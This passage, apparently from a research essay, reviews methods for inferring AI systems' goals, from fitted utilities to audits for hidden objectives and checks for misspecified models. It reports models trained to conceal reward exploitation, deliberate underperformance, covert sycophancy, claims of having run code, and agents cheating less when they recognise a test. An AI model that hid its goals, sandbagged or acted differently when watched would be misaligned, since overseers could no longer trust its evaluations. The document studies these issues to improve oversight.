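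The test's pass rate alone is not a very good measure of whether a model has coherent values. Even a tiny dip in a curve counts as a failure, which probably explains why the model with the lowest score still had a clear upward trend. The test also passes curves that never move, so a model that always picked option A would score 100%, because it would choose the ladder statement exactly half the time at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also notably flat curves.

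### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities affect a model's work. For each of seven models, they fitted utilities over policies and over lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. These utilities predicted held-out choices with at least 88.9% accuracy for every combination of model and subject. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

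Other language models judged the entries without seeing the incentives. Excluding ties, they preferred the work done for the more desirable outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The same judges could detect other differences in quality:

| Change to the prompt | Share of wins | Combinations with a reliable improvement |
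|---|---|---|
| More desirable outcome instead of less desirable | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Added plea for effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | not applicable |

Larger differences in utility did not produce larger effects, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. A plea for effort improved their work, so the models were not already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes don't show that the outcomes motivate a model.

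A model's preferences sometimes predict its other behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' preferences among entities with the models' donation advice, refusals and task performance. According to the UK AI Security Institute, where the team did this work, two ways of eliciting the preferences gave highly consistent results. Zhou and Ackerman's summary is that advice and refusals followed the preferences, but the effects on performance were mixed or absent. Recommending a charity is a choice between options, so it is much closer to the questions that elicited the preferences than writing a better essay is.

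### Choices among real tasks

In *Utility Engineering*, the model's answer had no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever option they chose. The options included short or long versions of the same task, questions from the website Quora, and professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of paid work.

Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when the two kinds of task required the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly every model showed the strongest preference for questions designed to elicit the kind of writing models produce when they can write about anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure. But the leisure questions were the only synthetic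 ones in that comparison, and the models preferred well-written questions, so some of the preference may be for how the questions were written.

The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. It looks like evidence that a model seeks approval, as the assistant in the earlier examples might, but a model could avoid awkward questions and still answer them honestly. The experiment does not show what the model would say if it had to answer, as a deployed assistant usually does.

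More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices of Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. Some of the weaker models strongly favoured the first option, or the second, regardless of its content. Without these models, the correlation was −0.60 for the Quora questions and only −0.25 for the professional tasks, where it was no longer statistically significant. More capable models may therefore be more coherent partly because they have less position bias. Wang and colleagues object that a model whose choices depend on position is incoherent anyway. That is a fair description of its behaviour, but an observer can't learn from position bias which tasks the model prefers.

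### Why fitted utilities may not carry over

The simplest explanation is that the models have no stable goals, only habits of answering that a utility function happens to summarise. Reversals on the ladders fit this explanation, and so does the change in implied medical costs when a prompt included a probability. But some preferences are very stable. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that one model's task utilities, refitted in three independent runs, correlated at 0.94 with the originals. Simple functions of the model's internal activations also predicted its preferences beyond what descriptions of the tasks could explain. These results are good evidence of a stable disposition to choose some tasks over others, but weaker evidence of a goal, because a habit can also be stable and represented internally.

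Alternatively, the models may have goals that their answers to survey-like questions reveal poorly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fitted preferences to three models' answers in 15 choice tests (ten established, five designed for the study) and separately to their moves in three games about sharing costs and resources. They estimated how much weight each model gave to its own earnings, a partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. To avoid mistaking poor play for selfishness, they also estimated how far ahead each model planned, how much it discounted the future, and how often it acted at random or repeated itself.

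The models valued a partner's earnings about as much as their own in the choice tests, but gave them almost no weight in the games. In the final round of every game, the models chose higher earnings for themselves than preferences fitted to the tests predicted. Preferences fitted to one game, however, had some predictive value in the others, so something about the models' decisions was stable across games that the choice tests did not capture.

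The accuracy of the inference also depended on the game. When Abels and colleagues instructed models to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on the environment was 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third, where the players drew on a shared resource. Restraint in that game can raise a player's own earnings as well as protect the resource, so the two motives may have been hard to tell apart. An observer who saw only the third game would have badly underestimated how closely the models followed the instruction.

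The incentive experiment may also have been too weak to detect goals the models had. Zhou and Ackerman's checks show that the judges could see differences in quality, but not that the models believed their effort would affect the outcome. A model might care about the outcome but think that the sponsor was fictional, or that a better essay would hardly change its chance of winning. As in the medical example, the observer would need to know the model's beliefs to predict its behaviour.

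A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the model's estimate of whether effort will help. Suppose a model prefers one outcome to another by 3 in log-odds, enough to choose it 95% of the time, and follows the same Boltzmann rule when deciding whether to make an extra effort. If it estimates that the effort raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the incentive is 5% of the full difference, or 0.15, which makes extra effort at most about 4 percentage points more likely. If work with extra effort wins 77% of the time, as it did after a plea for effort, work for the preferred outcome would win about 51% of the time, and the difference from 50% is well within the experiment's margin of error. If the model estimated that effort raised its chance by 50 points, the win rate could be as high as 60%, which the experiment would have detected.

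The experiment is therefore evidence against models having both strong motives and a belief that their effort matters a lot, but it provides little evidence about models that think their effort hardly matters. The effect of harmful outcomes shows that a stated consequence can change a model's work, although training to avoid harmful requests could explain this without any wider set of goals. The contrast between desirable and undesirable outcomes was also fairly mild, since even the low-ranked outcome saved lives for most subjects.

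In *do llms have desires*, an online discussion of the experiment, a reader pointed to a study in which models' reports of their motivation matched their choices. The reply was that Zhou and Ackerman had kept the task the same and varied only the outcome, whereas a model that reports liking a task may partly be predicting that it will do it well. This distinction also applies to the choices among real tasks, since a model that avoids tedious work may have a stable preference about what it does without caring about the outcome. Preferences about outcomes would matter most if a model were choosing how to act in the world.

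Poor channels seem to explain more of these results than a complete absence of goals does, mainly because preferences carried over between games and from choices to donation advice. But these decisions were fairly similar. A harder test would give a model an unfamiliar decision, with good reason to believe its choice would determine which of two outcomes happened, and check whether it chose the outcome that its fitted utilities ranked higher.

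## How can an observer find out that the model is wrong, and correct it?

An observer can detect a wrong model by checking whether any candidate goal makes the observed outputs likely. Bayes' theorem isn't enough for this, because it only compares the candidates with each other and they may all predict badly. If they do, either the learned channel is wrong or the true goal is missing from the list. The observer can then revise the model, but every correction has a drawback, and some errors can't be detected from the outputs.

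### Checking the predictions

A predictive check takes some feature of the outputs, works out how much it should vary under each goal, and asks whether the observed value is plausible. For the tactful assistant, which seeks accuracy but corrects only 58% of mistakes, the obvious feature is the correction rate. If a goal predicts a rate of c, the rate in n independent replies has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/n). With 100 replies:

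| Goal | Predicted rate | Standard error | Distance to 58% | Chance of a rate at least this far off, in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 4.0 points | 5.5 standard errors | about 1 in 2 million |
| Approval | 40% | 4.9 points | 3.7 standard errors | about 1 in 5,000 |

The observer should doubt both goals, even though the odds by now typically favour approval over accuracy by 380 to 1. In this case the check also gives a fairly early warning. After 30 replies, a rate of 58% is already two standard errors from the nearer prediction, when the odds for approval are typically only about 6 to 1.

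Such checks can't detect an error that leaves the predicted outputs unchanged. For example, if the observer allows mixed goals, the model passes the check even with the wrong weight of 0.41 on accuracy. More replies to the same kind of user won't reveal the error. The degenerate explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe pass every check for the same reason. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) cites Karl Popper's view that data can refute a model but never verify it.

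A check is also nearly certain to pass if it uses the feature the observer used to fit the model. A better check uses a feature the observer left out of the fit, such as whether the correction rate differs between medicine and trivia.

### Checks for learned channels

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues found that a network trained on a wrong simulator can produce posteriors that look legitimate (*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, 2024). Checks that start from the posterior, such as simulating new data from it, are therefore unreliable.

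Their test examines the data before the network turns them into a posterior. A summary network compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers, and training pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a fixed bell curve. If real data resemble the simulations, their summaries should follow the same curve. The test measures the mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2E[k(z, u)].

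Here z and z′ are summaries of observed data, u and u′ are draws from the bell curve, and k measures how similar two summaries are. The result is close to zero when members of each group are as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own.

In one example, a simulator of people's reaction times left out the slow responses that occasionally occur when their minds wander. The network's posterior then differed considerably from one computed by a conventional sampling method, although the two nearly matched when the simulator was right. An observer who can compute the posterior both ways could treat such a disagreement as a warning that the model may be wrong.

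*Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (Chatha, Bu and Zelner, 2026) trains a network to estimate the evidence, which is the probability of a dataset averaged over the prior. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with lower evidence than the real one. For the assistant, an observer who gives the two goals even prior odds expects about 40 or about 80 corrections in 100 replies, depending on the goal. Only about 2 in 10,000 simulated datasets would have a less probable count than the observed 58, so the test would reject the model. If the observer allowed every mixture of the two goals, 58 would be an ordinary count and the model would pass.

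The result also depends on how the observer represents the data. An assistant that corrected all 100 mistakes would fail a test on the number of corrections, because 100 is unlikely under either goal, but it would pass a test on the exact sequence of replies, because an unbroken run of corrections is the most probable sequence under the accuracy goal. Chatha and colleagues warn that their kind of network assumes continuous data and may work poorly with many dimensions, so an observer would first have to reduce text to a short list of features.

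A test may also fail because the network was badly trained rather than because the simulator is wrong. Chatha and colleagues check for this by training a classifier to tell simulated datasets from ones their network generates. If the classifier does better than chance, they distrust the estimated evidence. Delaunoy considers overconfident approximations more harmful than cautious ones because overconfidence can lead a scientist to reject a correct model.

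### Does any utility function fit?

An observer can sometimes test whether any utility function fits a model's answers by asking for the same information in two ways. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this with six language models' judgements of users' preferences, not with the models' own goals. They gave each model a description of what a person wanted from a flight, apartment or hotel. In some questions, they asked for the most the person would pay for an option. In others, they gave two options with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

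Suppose a model predicts that a person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $400 for another, and the listed prices are $250 and $330. The person would gain $50 from the first and $70 from the second, so the second could cost $20 more before the person became indifferent between them. If the model answers $45 when asked directly how much more the second could cost, no pair of values fits all three answers. The best-fitting values are about $292 and $408, which leave an error of about $8 on each answer. Ford and colleagues calculate this error over many questions, each asked 15 times, and test whether it is larger than random variation would produce.

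The questions for each model fell into nine groups. For five of the six models, no utility function fitted any group, and for the sixth, four groups had no utility function that fitted. The typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotels. The two ways of asking led to clear preferences for opposite options in 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model.

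The size of the error matters more than whether the test rejects the model, because with enough repetitions the test would detect a discrepancy of a few cents. A utility function that is off by 2% may be good enough for an observer who only wants to know which flight to book. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same at every price, and it doesn't show which way of asking is more accurate. A model could also pass while being consistently wrong about the person. But an auditor could run a similar test on an AI system's own choices, and a large leftover error would mean that no set of reward weights describes those choices.

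### Testing the method on known behaviours

To find out whether an inference is right, and not just consistent, researchers need systems whose hidden goals or behaviours they already know. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward, which researchers had trained it to conceal. In another game, teams that could only exchange text with models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

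People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* therefore uses an automated investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which can investigate each model many times. It could always chat with the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues varied what else it could do:

| Addition to ordinary chat | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
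| Making the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Reading reports of 50 conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three most successful techniques did no better than ordinary chat, largely because the investigator rarely used them well. The investigator could also make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, so these figures overstate how well an observer who has to act on a single conclusion would do.

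Good evidence did not always lead to the right hypothesis. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator read summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy. The observer of the tactful assistant makes a similar mistake by explaining an unfamiliar habit with a familiar goal.

Even the known behaviours are less certain than they seem. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 of the *AuditBench* models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the ordinary model it came from, with the 95% interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. The six that failed included the models meant to defer to users,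 to flatter them and to favour Russian interests.

These were smaller versions built on Qwen3-14B, whereas the success rates in the table come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all the Llama versions showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model, though this is an easier standard to meet. The screening therefore doesn't overturn the success rates, but it does mean that researchers should measure a model's behaviour before treating its label as the truth. Otherwise, they may count it as a failure when an investigator finds nothing, even though there was little to find.

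Wrong labels do more damage if an observer uses the models to learn a channel. Suppose the observer trains 13 test assistants to seek approval, but six of them still behave like accuracy-seekers and correct 80% of mistakes, while the other seven correct 40%. The observer would learn an average correction rate of about 58% for approval. The tactful assistant would then match the approval goal almost perfectly, so the predictive check that exposed the error would now pass.

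### Making the observer less sure

The simplest correction is to give each output less weight. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

P(θ | outputs) ∝ P(θ) × Π q(yᵢ|θ)^α.

Tempering multiplies each output's contribution to the log-odds by α. With α = 0.1, 100 replies from the tactful assistant typically give odds of 1.8 to 1 for approval, instead of 380 to 1. But a fixed α only delays the wrong conclusion, because the replies still favour approval on average. After 1,000 replies, the odds typically reach 380 to 1.

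Tempering works better when the observer has counted the same evidence more than once. If the assistant gives ten identical answers to each question, setting α = 0.1 makes the posterior exactly as wide as it should be. If the assumed channel was already correct, tempering slows learning. An observer of an ordinary accuracy-seeking assistant typically needs about 14 replies to become 99% sure of its goal, but about 140 with α = 0.1.

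Schmitt and colleagues point out that it is less obvious how to temper a likelihood that exists only as a simulator, because there is no formula to raise to a power. An observer who has trained a network to estimate the likelihood can temper the estimate. Delaunoy instead trains the networks with a technique called balancing, which makes their posteriors more likely to be too wide than too narrow. Balancing guards against imperfect training, but not against a simulator that behaves differently from the real system.

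### A larger model and better prompts

The observer could also add the missing habit to the model. Let t measure tact, so that

log-odds of a correction = 1.4 × reward gap − t.

For the general public, an assistant that seeks only accuracy and has t = 1.08 corrects 58% of mistakes. So does an assistant with no tact and a weight of 0.41 on accuracy, and so does one with any weight in between and a suitable amount of tact. The larger model includes the truth, but the data can no longer determine the goal. The posterior stays spread over this range of weights however many replies the observer collects, and its shape depends on the prior for t. This spread reflects what the observer can learn from the data better than the smaller model's confident answer does.

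Different prompts can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the observer also watches the assistant with engineers who value being corrected so highly that the approval gap is 1, the same as the accuracy gap. Without tact, an assistant with any mixture of the two goals would correct 80% of their mistakes. The tactful assistant corrects 58%, which after 100 replies is 5.5 standard errors below the expected 80%. Because the expected rate is the same for every candidate goal, these prompts give no direct information about the goal, but a surprising result on them must be due to the channel.

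The observer can then combine the data from the two groups of users. The engineers' data give a t of about 1.08, and with that value, the public's 58% implies a weight of 1 on accuracy. With 100 replies from each group, the standard error of the weight is about 0.16, so the earlier answer of 0.41 is nearly four standard errors below the new one. This assumes the assistant is equally tactful with both groups. If it were blunter with engineers, the observer would need another parameter and a third group of users to estimate it.

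Good prompts are harder to find when the observer doesn't know what to look for. In one *AuditBench* behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat. When it made the model write users' messages, the model often invented users who worked at Anthropic, which suggested what to test. With this technique, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

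### Evidence from inside the system

Two goals that produce the same outputs may still produce different internal activations. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or alter these activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

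Individual tools sometimes helped much more. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, in 8 with a tool that breaks activations into interpretable features, and in 14 with a second model trained to describe activations in words. Two of the prompting techniques reached 15, so the evidence could also be found without examining the model's activations.

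To use internal evidence, an observer needs a separate channel linking goals to activations, and that channel can also be wrong. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' activations to make the models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. An observer who treated such admissions as direct readings of a goal would still be using a misspecified channel.

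Kane and colleagues obtain a different kind of evidence by training the model a little further on examples of a suspected behaviour. They let this training change only a random subset of the parameters it would normally adjust, usually between 3% and 25% of them. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily than one that starts without it.

They tried this on five small models that behaved badly only when their instructions said that nobody would review the replies. Ten techniques for extracting admissions could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, but limited training distinguished each of the five from its control. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, and training 5% of the trainable parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training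 all of them. For lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model, the figure was zero.

The method requires permission to train the model, examples of the suspected behaviour and something to compare the result with. Some behaviours are also harder to learn than others. All five small models struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already did so. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. It distinguished all seven *AuditBench* models that passed their screening from the ordinary model, but those were the models with the clearest behaviour. The method also doesn't show when the behaviour would appear or what goal it serves.

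### When testing changes the channel

All these corrections assume that the system behaves in use as it does under observation. If it can recognise a test, there may be two channels, p(y|θ, test) and p(y|θ, use), and the observer may learn only the first. Suppose an approval-seeking assistant recognises that its "user" is an auditor who wants mistakes corrected. Its approval gap is then 1, so it corrects 80% of mistakes, exactly as an accuracy-seeker would. Every predictive check passes, and the observer cannot learn from any number of test replies that the assistant will correct only 40% of the public's mistakes. The assistant doesn't need to be hiding anything, because it seeks approval in both settings, but from people who want different things.

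Monitoring the system in use could reveal the difference. Developers typically have a second AI model review a system's actions and written reasoning. However, the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release testing indicates that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a system does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests concerned long tasks in which an agent must decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas one would expect the opposite if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made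 no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap was also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. A model's behaviour therefore seems to depend more on what it believes a test is for than on whether it recognises the test.

This may be changing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes some quick experiments in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. But if the difference is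 real, an observer who learned the channel from prompts labelled as tests would underestimate the probability of cheating on the unlabelled task by a factor of nearly five, which is an error of about 1.6 in the log-probability of each instance of cheating.

To correct for such a gap, an observer needs to know how much behaviour changes and in which direction. cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* for saying little about either. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. That figure doesn't show whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

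An observer can estimate part of the effect by giving a system the same task with several different stated purposes. If the outputs barely change, a channel learned in tests is more likely to hold in use, although the system may be ignoring the stated purposes and relying on subtler clues. Comparing tests with records of real use is more direct, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the difference. An observer can use these records to detect that the channel has changed, but not to learn the new channel for each goal, because nobody knows the goals of the systems in use.
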